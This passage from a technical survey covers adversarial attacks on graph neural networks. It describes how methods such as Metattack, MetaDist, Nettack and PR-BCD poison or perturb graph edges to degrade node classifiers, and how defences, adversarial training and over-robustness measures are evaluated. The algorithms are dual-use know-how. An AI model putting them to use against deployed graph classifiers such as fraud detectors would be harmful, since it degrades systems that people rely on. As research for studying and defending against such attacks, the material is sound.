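| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
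| First-order | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Metattack, training loss | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Metattack, pseudo-labels | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

The first-order attack did worse than DICE on all three graphs. Its gradient treats the weights as fixed, as an image attack does, and was of almost no use here. Accounting for training made the attack effective. On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN was less accurate than a logistic regression that uses only the node features and ignores the edges. With pseudo-labels, changing 10% of the edges raised the error to 34.5% on Cora-ML and 38.6% on Citeseer.

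The damage also carried over to DeepWalk, a method that learns a representation of each node from random walks, without labels or features. On PolBlogs, which has two classes, the error of a classifier trained on DeepWalk's output rose from 5.3% to 59.0%, worse than random guessing. But the attack depended heavily on seeing the graph. An attacker who saw only 30% of the nodes and made 10% changes raised the GCN's error to 21.2% on Cora-ML and barely affected it on Citeseer, where the error reached 28.7%.

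Zügner and Günnemann also tested how much of the harm came from the trained weights and how much from the altered graph, and found that nearly all of it came from the weights. They changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, then tested weights trained on each version of the graph on the other version. Weights trained on the clean graph reached 83% accuracy on the altered graph, compared with 85% on the clean one. Weights trained on the altered graph reached only 52% on the clean graph.

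Metattack is not designed to fool a fixed model, so its results do not show that one is safe. Xu and colleagues tested attacks on both fixed and retrained models with 5% of the edges changed. On a fixed GCN for Cora, Metattack raised the error from 18.2% to 22.7%, while their PGD attack raised it to 28.0%. For a model that can be retrained, they built a version of PGD that alternates between 20 training steps for the weights and one PGD step for the fractional flips. It raised the error to 30.8% on Cora, against 29.6% for Metattack. On Citeseer, the better of the two versions of this alternating attack reached 39.6%, against 39.7% for Metattack. Xu and colleagues warn that the weights from their alternating procedure may be poorly trained, which would inflate these errors. Still, relaxation appears to work against retrained models if the attack includes training in its search.

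Without that change, PGD fails. In experiments by Peng and Xu, a GCN trained on Cora after a PGD attack with cross-entropy was more accurate (83.7%) than one trained on the clean graph (82.8%).

### Flips gather around the labelled nodes

About 71% of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML added edges between nodes of different classes, and another 15% deleted edges within a class. DICE makes the same two kinds of change at random and does much less damage, so they cannot fully explain Metattack's effect. Zügner and Günnemann compared the new edges with ordinary ones by node degree, by how far apart their endpoints had been, and by how many shortest paths ran through them. They found no clear difference and left open why Metattack does more damage.

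In *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Zhan and Pei (2021) found that a large part of what changes is which node pairs the attack flips. On Cora, with a budget of 20% of all edges, Metattack made more flips between pairs of training nodes than there were edges between them originally. With a budget of 25%, flips also outnumbered the original edges for pairs with one training node and one other node. This happens because only labelled nodes contribute to the training loss, and in a two-layer GCN an edge can alter the learned weights only if one of its ends is a labelled node or a neighbour of one.

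To test whether location alone matters, Zhan and Pei forced DICE to make all its flips at training nodes, with 10% of them between two training nodes. This helped the attack little at small budgets, but with a budget of 50% of the edges, the error was 56% higher than with ordinary DICE.

The clustering also makes the attack fragile. A model's owner usually has a second set of labelled nodes, the validation set, for deciding when to stop training. Zhan and Pei simply swapped the two sets after the attack:

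| Edges changed in Cora | GCN trained on the original training set | GCN trained on the validation set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 71.6% accuracy | 81.2% accuracy |
| 20% | 55.9% accuracy | 80.5% accuracy |

An attacker who expected the swap could target both sets, with less of the budget for each. But the result shows that much of Metattack's strength in benchmarks comes from knowing exactly which nodes the owner will train on.

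Zhan and Pei then designed the Black-Box Gradient Attack for an attacker who knows no labels. It uses spectral clustering to sort the nodes into closely connected groups, which serve as classes. It divides the nodes into five parts, trains a surrogate on each part in turn, and computes five meta-gradients for every pair of nodes. It discards the half of the pairs whose five meta-gradients vary most, and flips the remaining pair with the highest total.

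The black-box attack's edge flips no longer gather around one training set, but the attack is far weaker. With 20% of Cora's edges changed and a new random training set for each test, a GCN misclassified 23.9% of nodes under this attack, 22.6% under Metattack using the same invented classes, and 21.3% when edges were added at random. Metattack caused 44.1% error at the same budget when it knew the training set. The comparison is not quite even, because the black-box attack could not join nodes with very dissimilar features. On Cora-ML, the black-box attack did better, causing 30.3% error against 24.8% for random edges.

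### Borrowing momentum to steady the gradient

An attacker who knows the training set still gets a noisy gradient. The 500 retraining runs described earlier showed that random starting weights alone can reverse the order of two edges. Liu and colleagues found that small random changes to the node features also add noise. On Citeseer, changes with a standard deviation of 0.001 made an edge's gradient fluctuate, although changes of about that size hardly affect the model's accuracy.

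Averaging over several retrained surrogates would reduce the first kind of noise, but would multiply the cost of an attack that already retrains after every flip. Liu and colleagues used momentum instead, a technique familiar from training neural networks and from image attacks. Each new gradient adds to a fading sum of the old ones:

$$G_t = \nabla_A L(A'_t) + p\,G_{t-1}, \qquad p = 0.8$$

Momentum makes sense here because consecutive graphs differ by only one edge, so the previous gradient is nearly a second measurement of the same quantity. If the true gradient stayed constant and the errors were independent, momentum of 0.8 would eventually reduce the variance as much as averaging nine separately trained surrogates, with no extra training. To reduce the noise from features, the attack averages the gradient over five slightly altered copies of the features.

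Together with the correction for curvature, these changes lowered a GCN's accuracy by 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points more than Metattack did on four datasets. Removing momentum alone raised accuracy by 1.5 points on Cora and by 0.3 to 0.8 on the others. Removing the averaging over noisy features raised it by 0.5 to 1.1. These effects are modest and may depend on the set-up. When Peng and Xu reran both attacks, the corrected one lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 5.2 points more than Metattack on three datasets, but by 1.9 points less on Cora.

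### MetaDist: a teacher that changes with the graph

Peng and Xu's attack, MetaDist, deals with the pseudo-labels, which Metattack computes once and treats as certain. If the surrogate gives a node a 55% chance of belonging to one class and 45% for another, Metattack records only the first class. The labels also come from a model trained on the clean graph, which the current graph resembles less and less as the attack proceeds.

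MetaDist uses two copies of the surrogate. The teacher starts out trained on the clean graph, and the student trains from the beginning on each new version of the altered graph. The teacher's full set of probabilities P serves as soft labels, and the attack tries to drive the student's probabilities Q away from them. It measures the distance with the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

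The ordinary KL divergence swaps P and Q. Its gradient grows as the student becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so it wastes the budget in the same way as cross-entropy. The reverse version multiplies each term by the student's probability, which shrinks the gradient for nodes where the student is very confident, whether right or wrong.

With two classes, the weight that a node receives can be worked out exactly. If q is the student's probability for the teacher's preferred class and p is the teacher's, then

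$$\sum_c \left|\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_c}\right| = 2q(1-q)\,\left|\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right|$$

The first factor, 2q(1 − q), is the weight from GraD's negative-probability loss. The second measures how far the student has moved from the teacher.

| Student's q | Negative probability | Reverse KL, teacher 95% sure | Reverse KL, teacher 60% sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
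| 0.2 | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.24 |

At the decision boundary, a node gets seven times as much weight when the teacher's confidence in its class is high as when it is low. This is sensible because low-confidence predictions are more likely to be wrong. The loss also continues to give substantial weight to nodes that have just crossed the boundary. A node at q = 0.2 keeps 94% of the weight it had at 0.5, compared with 64% under the negative-probability loss. This fits measurements on Cora and PolBlogs, where confidence in the wrong class was mostly 0.4 to 0.7 for nodes misclassified under GraD and mostly close to 1 for those misclassified under MetaDist.

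If the student is already surer of the right class than the teacher is, the divergence in the last row grows as the student becomes surer still, so the attack pushes that node toward the right class.

Peng and Xu also attribute the attack's success to larger gradients, over ten times the size of GraD's near the boundary. Larger gradients alone cannot help an attack that picks the largest entry, because multiplying every gradient by ten does not change their ranking. The relative weights of the nodes are a better explanation.

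Keeping the teacher up to date is delicate. Retraining it fully on the altered graph would turn it into a second student, and the divergence would vanish. Leaving its weights alone and showing it the altered graph would produce unreliable labels, because the teacher has never seen such a graph. MetaDist takes a middle course:

1. Train the student on the current graph.
2. Move the teacher's weights by one small step, using the student's final training gradient.
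3. Let both models predict the unlabelled nodes of the current graph, and backpropagate the divergence through the student's training.
4. Make the flip with the highest score, and repeat.

The table shows a GCN's accuracy after training on graphs with 5% of the edges changed. The best earlier attack is GraD on Cora and CiteSeer, the corrected attack by Liu and colleagues on Cora-ML, and, on PolBlogs, Metacon, which adds a contrastive loss to Metattack.

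| Dataset | Clean | PGD, Carlini-Wagner loss | Metattack | Best earlier attack | MetaDist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 82.8% | 80.5% | 75.2% | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| CiteSeer | 72.1% | 70.0% | 68.3% | 60.5% | 57.6% |
| PolBlogs | 95.2% | 85.7% | 77.6% | 74.0% | 68.1% |
| Cora-ML | 85.6% | 83.4% | 80.6% | 75.4% | 73.8% |

MetaDist also came first on all four datasets when the victim was a GAT, although its lead on Cora-ML was only 0.04 points. It beat the other meta-gradient attacks against three defended models too. The difference was clearest with Pro-GNN, which is designed to learn a cleaner graph while it trains. On PolBlogs, Pro-GNN's accuracy was at least 90.5% under every earlier attack but fell to 85.6% under MetaDist.

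Replacing the reverse divergence with the ordinary one raised the victim's accuracy by 4.8 to 9.8 points, while replacing the changing teacher with a static one raised it by 1.1 to 4.4. The first comparison may overstate the importance of the loss relative to the teacher, because the ordinary divergence was already known to waste the attack budget. Peng and Xu did not test the negative-probability loss in their framework. With a static teacher, MetaDist beat GraD by 1.1 to 3.6 points on three datasets but lost by 1.0 on CiteSeer, so its clear lead on CiteSeer depends on the teacher's updates.

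### Adversarial training, copied from images

Training can also be used to defend against edge flips. Adversarial training, the approach that Mądry and colleagues applied to images, trains a model on inputs that an attack has just altered:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{A'}\; L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A', X), y\big)$$

Poisoning and adversarial training both combine an attack with training, but in adversarial training the model's owner runs the attack to prepare the model for evasion attacks.

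Xu and colleagues extended adversarial training to edges in 2019. In each of 1,000 rounds, they ran 20 steps of their PGD attack and then updated the weights once. With a budget of 5% of the edges, the error under attack fell from 28.0% to 22.0% on Cora and from 36.0% to 32.2% on Citeseer, while the error on the clean graphs hardly changed. The next table shows the error on Cora for different budgets.

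| Budget in training | No attack | 5% attack | 10% attack | 20% attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.1% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| 5% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 32.1% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 23.9% | 26.4% | 36.3% |
| 20% | 21.3% | 26.5% | 31.0% | 33.5% |

A model trained against 5% changes gained almost no robustness against 10% changes. Training against larger budgets helped more broadly but somewhat reduced accuracy on the clean graph.

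### Perfect robustness by memory

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* argues that such results can be misleading. In the transductive setting, the model's owner has already seen the clean graph, including all the test nodes. The owner can store that graph and use it in place of any altered version. The predictions then never change, so the error under attack equals the error on the clean graph.

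This trivial defence is also the best possible solution to the adversarial training problem. An attacker can always choose to change nothing, so no model's error under attack can be lower than its clean error. A model with the lowest possible clean error reaches that limit when combined with the stored graph. Storing the graph is therefore enough to reach the optimum, even if the model itself cannot handle altered edges.

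The defence offers no protection against poisoning, because the owner's stored graph is then the altered one. It also fails in the inductive setting, where new nodes arrive after training. The stored graph has no edges for a new node, so the model has to rely on incoming edges that an attacker may have placed.

Real models do not store the graph explicitly, but self-training can have a similar effect. In self-training, a first model predicts classes for the unlabelled nodes, and a second model trains on all the nodes with those predictions as labels. The second model therefore learns a label for every test node that was predicted from the clean graph. The researchers tested a GCN on Cora with and without self-training and adversarial training, against a PGD attack on 10% of the edges. Self-training produced most of the improvement that Xu and colleagues had credited to adversarial training.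 Adding adversarial training to self-training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could reduce robustness.

The problem was obvious in GPRGNN, a more flexible model. It first processes each node's features separately, then mixes in information from nodes up to ten edges away, with a learned weight for each distance. If all the weight is on distance zero, the edges have no effect. After adversarial training with a budget equal to 100% of the edges, combined with self-training, its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant however many edges the attack changed, because it had memorised which features went with which predicted class. A GCN trained in the same way could not ignore the edges, and its accuracy fell quickly.

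The reduction from 28.0% to 22.0% is real, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle altered edges around nodes it has never seen. The same doubt applies to the rest of the earlier work, since all eight previous studies of adversarial training that the paper lists used the transductive setting.

### What is left when the test nodes are new

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the test nodes removed from the training graph. They trained against PR-BCD with a budget of 20% and tested each finished model with a fresh PR-BCD attack. The table shows accuracy before and after an attack with a budget of 25% of the edges, counted over the test nodes.

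| Dataset | GCN, normal training | GPRGNN, normal training | GPRGNN, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 79.9% → 44.1% | 81.8% → 52.0% | 79.9% → 66.3% |
| Cora-ML | 82.5% → 38.0% | 83.5% → 46.6% | 82.5% → 69.0% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% → 38.0% | 74.2% → 45.9% | 72.6% → 64.3% |
| PubMed | 77.4% → 39.3% | 78.8% → 42.7% | 80.4% → 68.8% |

Adversarial training works on graphs even when models can't rely on memory, but the choice of model matters a lot. On Citeseer, it improved a GCN's accuracy under attack by only 5.8 points, compared with 18.4 for GPRGNN. A certificate for Citeseer supports the result, which is useful because the attack might have missed the defended models' weak points. For a version of GPRGNN that takes a majority vote over many randomly altered graphs, adversarial training raised the share of nodes with a correct prediction guaranteed against any three added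 edges from 44.1% to 70.7%.

Part of the gain may come from the model relying less on the graph. On a small social network, GPRGNN learned to ignore the edges almost completely when the training attack could concentrate its flips on any node. When the researchers also limited the flips at each node, the model became robust but still used the edges.

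## What counts as a small change to a graph?

In image attacks, the limit ε on pixel changes is a proxy for preserving the image's meaning. If no pixel value in a photograph of a panda moves by more than a few levels out of 256, anyone who compares the two versions can still see a panda in both, so a changed prediction must be the classifier's mistake.

A count of edge flips has no such check. Zügner and colleagues (2018) gave two reasons: an attacker can't make a change to an edge arbitrarily small, and nobody can inspect a large graph by eye. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) considered whether the flips also change a node's correct label. If the flips give the node a neighbourhood typical of another class, the new prediction may be correct, in which case the attack has not exposed an error.

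### A small budget and a node with two neighbours

Suppose a paper in a citation network has two neighbours, both from its own field. With four flips, an attacker can replace the whole neighbourhood by deleting both edges and linking the paper to two papers from another field. Four flips are 0.05% of the 7,981 edges in Cora-ML. A budget of 5%, typical of the experiments described so far, allows 399 flips, enough to do this to 99 such papers.

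*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* reports that most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three neighbours. In the paper's test of PR-BCD, a global attack, against a GCN on this graph, most of the nodes that the attack caused the GCN to misclassify had received more edge flips than they originally had edges.

### Keeping the degree distribution

Nettack has a further rule, meant to keep the altered graph looking realistic. In many networks, most nodes have few edges and a handful have very many, and the share of nodes with degree d falls roughly as d^(−α), a pattern called a power law. Nettack tests whether the degrees before and after the attack could come from the same power law:

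$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\Big[\sum_i \log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\Big]^{-1}, \qquad \Lambda = 2\,\big(\ell_{\text{clean}} + \ell_{\text{altered}} - \ell_{\text{pooled}}\big)$$

The sum runs over the n nodes with a degree of at least d_min. Each ℓ is the log-likelihood of a set of degrees under the power law fitted to that set. If one power law describes both graphs about as well as two separate ones, Λ is close to 0. Nettack allows a flip only if Λ stays below 0.004. This threshold is very strict, because two untouched samples from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. Zügner and colleagues reasoned that someone looking for tampering would rather investigate many false alarms than miss a manipulated graph.

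At each greedy step, Nettack discards the flips that would fail the test and picks the best of the rest. The permitted flips depend on those already made, but each flip changes the degrees of only two nodes, so updating Λ takes a fixed number of operations. The rule would be harder to apply in PGD, which would need a way to project fractional edges onto the set of graphs that pass.

A similar rule covers node features, which in Cora-ML record the words in a paper's abstract. Nettack may add a word only if it has appeared often enough alongside words the paper already contains. Without this rule, the attack added words like "david" to papers on neural networks.

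Nettack still succeeded under both rules. Without the degree test, the degrees drifted further from a common power law with each flip, but the test does little to protect the labels. Λ depends on the degrees only through the count n and the sum of the log degrees, and neither depends on which nodes are joined to which. Gosch and colleagues show how to exploit this with a swap that removes an edge i–j between two nodes of one class and an edge u–v between two nodes of the other, then adds i–v and u–j. All four degrees stay the same, so Λ does too, but each node has exchanged a neighbour of its own class for one of the other class. Repeating the swap can turn a graph where most edges join nodes of the same class into one where most do not.

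Li and colleagues, who designed the SGA attack, proposed instead to measure how noticeable an attack is by the change in degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. The swap also leaves assortativity unchanged if the exchanged endpoints have equal degrees.

### A limit at every node

A more direct solution gives each node its own budget. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* introduced LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD that keeps the global budget and limits the flips at each node to half its original degree, rounded down (a quarter on ogbn-arxiv). Each flip counts against the budgets of both nodes it involves. Under the half-degree limit, a node with two or three neighbours can therefore be part of only one flip. A node with one neighbour can't be part of any, although an attacker can still affect it by changing its neighbour's edges.

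These limits complicate the projection. PR-BCD has to satisfy one total, so subtracting the same number μ from every value is enough. With a limit at each node, there are thousands of overlapping totals, and finding the nearest allowed point becomes too expensive. LR-BCD uses a greedy selection instead:

1. Sort the fractional flips by value, from largest to smallest.
2. Keep a flip's value if both of its ends have enough budget left. Otherwise set it to 0.
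3. Subtract each value that is kept from the global budget and from the budgets of both ends.
4. Stop when the next flip would exceed the global budget.

Suppose three flips have values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the global budget is two flips, and the first two flips share a node with a budget of one. LR-BCD keeps 0.9, sets the second value to 0 because the shared node has only 0.1 left, and keeps 0.3 if the nodes at its ends have enough budget. The nearest allowed point would be (0.65, 0.35, 0.3), where the second flip stays above 0. LR-BCD's greedy selection is fast and leaves few fractional values, but it can reset a promising flip to 0 when one of its nodes has little budget left. At the end of the attack, the same selection runs with every flip counting as a full unit, which produces whole edges without random draws.

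Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared the two attacks on CoraML. With a budget of 10% of the edges, a GCN's accuracy was 58.5% under PR-BCD and 64.4% under LR-BCD. The gap widened from 2.8 percentage points with a 2% budget to 10.2 with a 20% budget, as expected if larger global budgets let PR-BCD concentrate more flips on single nodes. The results in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* follow the same pattern. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on test nodes that were absent during training.

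| Graph | Clean | PR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 25% | LR-BCD, 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 79.9% | 59.1% | 60.8% | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 38.0% | 48.5% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 51.7% | 54.7% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
| PubMed | 77.4% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 39.3% | 52.8% |

Even with the per-node limits, the GCN still lost 17 to 23 points at a 10% budget, so its weakness is not just a result of attackers replacing whole neighbourhoods.

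Neither attack finds the best possible flips, so the gap between them only roughly measures how much the limits weaken an attacker. PR-BCD is allowed to produce every graph that LR-BCD is, yet with a 25% budget LR-BCD lowered a GAT's accuracy by 6 to 7 points more on Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, the evolutionary search by Akhondzadeh and colleagues reduced the GCN's accuracy to 56.1% within the per-node limits, which is lower than PR-BCD managed without them. Without the limits, the same search reduced it to 42.0%, so the limits made a difference of 14 points for this stronger attack instead of 6.

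### Graphs with a known best answer

None of these rules ensures that the altered graph still supports the original label. To check whether it does, Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from a contextual stochastic block model, a random process whose probabilities they knew exactly. Each node gets one of two classes by a coin toss. Its 21 features come from a bell-shaped distribution around its class's mean, and K is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Two nodes of the same class share an edge with probability p = 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability q = 0.15%. With these values, a node in a 1,000-node graph has, on average, about as many same-class and different-class neighbours as a node in Cora. For each K, the researchers trained models on ten graphs. They then added a new node to each graph 1,000 times, each time attacking the model's prediction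 for that node.

Because the process is known, so is the best possible classifier, the Bayes classifier, which picks the more likely class given all the data. For two classes of equal size, the odds for a new node work out as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{own class})}{P(\text{other class})} = Kz + w\,(s-d), \qquad w = \log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)} \approx 1.44$$

Here s is the number of neighbours from the node's own class, and d is the number from the other class. The number z is the position of the node's features on the line between the two class means, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint towards its own class. A typical node has z = K/2.

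When K = 1.5, a typical node's features contribute about 1.1, less than a single neighbour does. With two neighbours of its own class, the node's total is 4.0. Adding edges to nodes of the other class lowers it to 2.6, then 1.1, then −0.3, so the other class becomes the better answer after the third edge. A model that switches its prediction is therefore mistaken only if it does so before the third edge.

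The formula also supports the per-node limit of half the degree. If more than three quarters of a node's neighbours belong to its own class, that many edge flips can't give the other class a majority.

Gosch and colleagues applied the Bayes classifier to each altered graph and counted a node's label as changed if the classifier's prediction for that node changed. The table shows how many nodes' labels an attacker can change, by this measure, within a given budget.

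| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and edges | Label changed: 1 flip | Label changed: flips equal to degree | Label changed: degree plus two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 1.5 | 76.5% | 93.1% | 6.8% | 49.1% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

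The last column uses the budget from the original Nettack experiments. If edges matter much for the prediction, that budget is large enough to change the correct label of almost every node. The researchers built these altered graphs by linking the target only to nodes of the other class, so the figures don't mean that most altered graphs within the budget have a changed label.

### Over-robustness

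Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust at a node if it agrees with the Bayes classifier on the clean graph but keeps its prediction after the Bayes classifier's answer has changed. An adversarial example is the reverse case, where the model's prediction changes but the Bayes classifier's does not.

Over-robustness is calculated from two averages. The first is the number of flips a prediction withstands relative to the node's degree, averaged over the nodes. The second is the same average, except that counting stops at each node once the correct answer changes. Over-robustness is the difference between the two, as a share of the first. If a model withstands four flips at a node but the correct answer changes at the third, only the first two are desirable, so half of the measured robustness at that node is over-robustness.

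The result depends heavily on the attack. With K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the node's degree, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a weak attack that links the target to the most similar nodes of the other class. Under Nettack it was 11.4%, and under a greedy version of PR-BCD it was 7.6%. At K = 1.5, the three figures were 19.8%, 2.4% and 1.4%. Strong attacks usually change the GCN's prediction before the correct answer changes, so little of the robustness they measure is over-robustness. So although the usual budgets allow many graphs whose correct label has changed, strong attacks on a GCN mostly find real errors.

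The concern is greater for defended models. Edge flips cannot affect a network that ignores edges, and at K = 0.5 over-robustness accounted for 26.4% of such a network's measured robustness even under Nettack. A defence that scores well by giving edges less weight could have the same flaw. Gosch and colleagues reduced over-robustness by using label propagation, which spreads the known training labels along the edges. When they applied it to the GCN's output at K = 0.5, over-robustness under the weak attack fell from 30.3% to 20.9% and accuracy on clean graphs rose from 71.5% to 86.1%.

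They also generated graphs with power-law degrees to find out whether Nettack's degree test helps. Over-robustness was almost the same with and without the test.

### How far this carries over to real graphs

Nobody knows the best possible classifier for Cora, so over-robustness can't be measured there directly. Gosch and colleagues instead added edges from a node to similar-looking nodes of a single wrong class, and counted how many a GCN's prediction could withstand. On Cora-ML, the median for nodes with one neighbour was more than ten. It seems doubtful that one genuine edge should outweigh ten to another class, and the researchers conjecture that the most robust quarter of predictions are over-robust. They say the least robust quarter accounts for the GCN's known vulnerability to attacks.

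Cora resembles the synthetic graphs in one important way, since most of its nodes also have few neighbours. But it has seven classes and 1,433 features, and its edges don't form independently. The share of changed labels also depends strongly on K, and the experiments don't show which value would match Cora. If Cora's features were as informative as those at K = 5, the problem would be minor. On ogbn-arxiv, at least, using the edges greatly improves accuracy, so they carry a lot of information that the features lack.

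A more basic objection is that adding edges doesn't change a node's true label. In the synthetic process, the coin toss sets the class before the edges are generated, so adding edges later changes only the best guess about the class. Likewise, a fraudster who befriends honest users is still a fraudster, and a paper's topic doesn't change when someone inserts a false citation. The reply is that a model given only the altered graph can't distinguish false edges from real ones, and one that gives less weight to all edges will make more mistakes on clean graphs. That reply is strongest where tampering is rare. The Bayes classifier assumes that every edge came from the original process, and where attacks are common, a classifier that gives less weight to edges could be more accurate.

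### Edges between dissimilar nodes

False edges do sometimes stand out. Wu and colleagues found that the attacks they studied tended to add edges rather than delete them, and to link the target to nodes with different features and labels. Because a GCN averages over neighbours, a new neighbour pulls the target furthest towards another class when its features are typical of that class. Similarly, on the synthetic graphs, linking the target to the least similar nodes of the other class was a much stronger attack on a GCN than linking it to random ones, although both change the Bayes classifier's prediction equally fast.

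For binary features such as words, Wu and colleagues measured similarity with the Jaccard score:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}$$

M₁₁ is the number of words found in both papers, and M₀₁ and M₁₀ are the numbers found in only one or the other. If two abstracts have 50 distinct words each and share ten, the score is 10/90, or 0.11. In one example from CORA-ML, Nettack attacked a node with three neighbours. It deleted the edge to a neighbour whose score with the target was 0.113 and added edges to two nodes that shared no words with the target.

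Their defence removes edges between very dissimilar nodes before training. They report that it protects against targeted attacks without lowering the GCN's accuracy. It relies on genuine edges joining similar nodes, so it should work less well on heterophilic graphs. Even on CORA-ML the margin is narrow, because a score of 0.113 counted as similar.

An attacker can respond by adding similarity to the constraints. If the attack leaves the features alone, every pair's similarity score is fixed, so the attacker can remove the pairs below the threshold from the candidates at the start. This is easier to handle than the degree test or the per-node limits, because whether a flip is allowed doesn't depend on the other flips. Greedy attacks and PGD can run unchanged on the shorter list. The black-box attack by Zhan and Pei already had a rule of this kind.

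A stricter version of the filter could compare each node with the average of its neighbours, but Gosch and colleagues argue that this wouldn't stop an attacker either. The features of the two classes overlap, so a large enough graph will contain many nodes from the other class that resemble nodes in the target's class.

The constraint makes attacks weaker. On the synthetic graphs, linking the target to the most similar nodes of the other class worked about as poorly against a GCN as linking it to random nodes of that class. But an attacker who knows the filter's threshold doesn't have to use the most similar nodes, and can choose the most damaging edges among all those that pass the filter.

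## Does searching over edge flips directly beat following gradients?

A direct search tries whole edge flips and keeps those that do the most damage, without using fractional edges or gradients. On small citation networks it can beat gradient attacks by a wide margin, provided the attacker is allowed tens or hundreds of flips and can run the model hundreds of thousands of times. This advantage disappears when only one flip is allowed, and it has been small when thousands are.

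### Exact scores on a simpler model

Nettack, from 2018, is the oldest of these searches. Its greedy loop has four steps:

1. Train the linearised GCN on the clean graph and fix its weights.
2. List every flip that touches a node under the attacker's control and passes the degree test, and every permitted change to a node's features.
3. Calculate the target's margin after each of these changes.
4. Make the most damaging change and return to step 2, until the budget is spent.

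Step 3 would be slow if every candidate flip needed a fresh run of the model. Zügner and colleagues avoided this by working out how a flip changes the linear model's scores. The target t's scores are a weighted sum over the features of all nodes, and the weight on node v is

$$[\hat A^2]_{tv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t\,\tilde d_v}} \sum_k \frac{\tilde a_{tk}\,\tilde a_{kv}}{\tilde d_k}$$

where ã is 1 for two nodes that share an edge and for a node paired with itself. Each term in the sum is a two-step path from t to v through some node k. Flipping the edge m–n changes only the terms that involve that edge or the degrees of m and n, so a fixed number of operations corrects each weight. Only nodes within two steps of the target have a weight above zero, which keeps the number of corrections small.

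In a direct attack on Cora-ML, each round compares up to 2,809 flips this way. The search is much less effective when the attacker can't modify the target directly. When Nettack could alter only five random neighbours, a retrained GCN classified 67% of the targets correctly on Cora and 86% on PolBlogs, compared with 1% and 6% after direct attacks.

Scoring each edge flip exactly removes the error that curvature causes in gradient estimates, at least on the linear model, but a greedy search still misses pairs of flips that work only when made together.

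### Learning an attack, or breeding one

Dai and colleagues treated the attack as a game of several moves. In each move, an agent picks two nodes, one after the other, and the attack adds or deletes the edge between them. At the end, the agent receives a reward of +1 if the model's answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. Q-learning trains a function to estimate this final reward for each choice. In a graph of N nodes, picking the two nodes separately means comparing about 2N options per move instead of N², or 5,416 instead of 7.3 million on Cora.

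The Q-function is itself a GNN shared across many targets, so once trained it can attack new targets without querying the attacked model about them. On Cora, it lowered accuracy on such targets from 80.2% to 75.0%, a little over half of the largest drop the budget allowed.

Their other search was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and makes random changes. It used 100 candidates and ten rounds, and scored each candidate by the model's cross-entropy loss.

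Both searches clearly beat the gradient attack on a task that involved classifying graphs by whether they had one, two or three separate pieces. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, with five rounds of message passing, the gradient attack lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 75.5%. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 49.5% and the genetic algorithm to 42.5%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the gradient attack did worse because the model pools all its nodes into one vector, which spreads the gradient almost evenly over the possible edges.

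The methods' results were much closer on node classification, where the attacker could delete only one edge within two steps of the target. So few deletions were possible that the researchers could also try them all. The table gives a GCN's accuracy. Finance is a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
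| None | 71.6% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| Random deletion | 67.6% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| Gradient | 63.0% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 63.7% | 71.2% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 62.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
| Every deletion tried | 62.5% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

On the three citation networks, following the gradient did 93% to 95% of the greatest possible damage, so search could do little better. On Finance, following the gradient did only 68%, while reinforcement learning did 94%.

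GRABNEL later applied Bayesian optimisation to attacks on graph classifiers. This method fits a statistical model to the results of earlier queries and uses that model to choose the next query, which suits an attacker with a limited number of queries. For attacks on many nodes at once, though, gradient methods such as PR-BCD became the standard, and few researchers pursued genetic search.

### How EvA searches

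Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that the early genetic attack took a sound approach but failed because of its loss and its random changes. Their own version, EvA (ICLR 2026), attacks a fixed, trained model.

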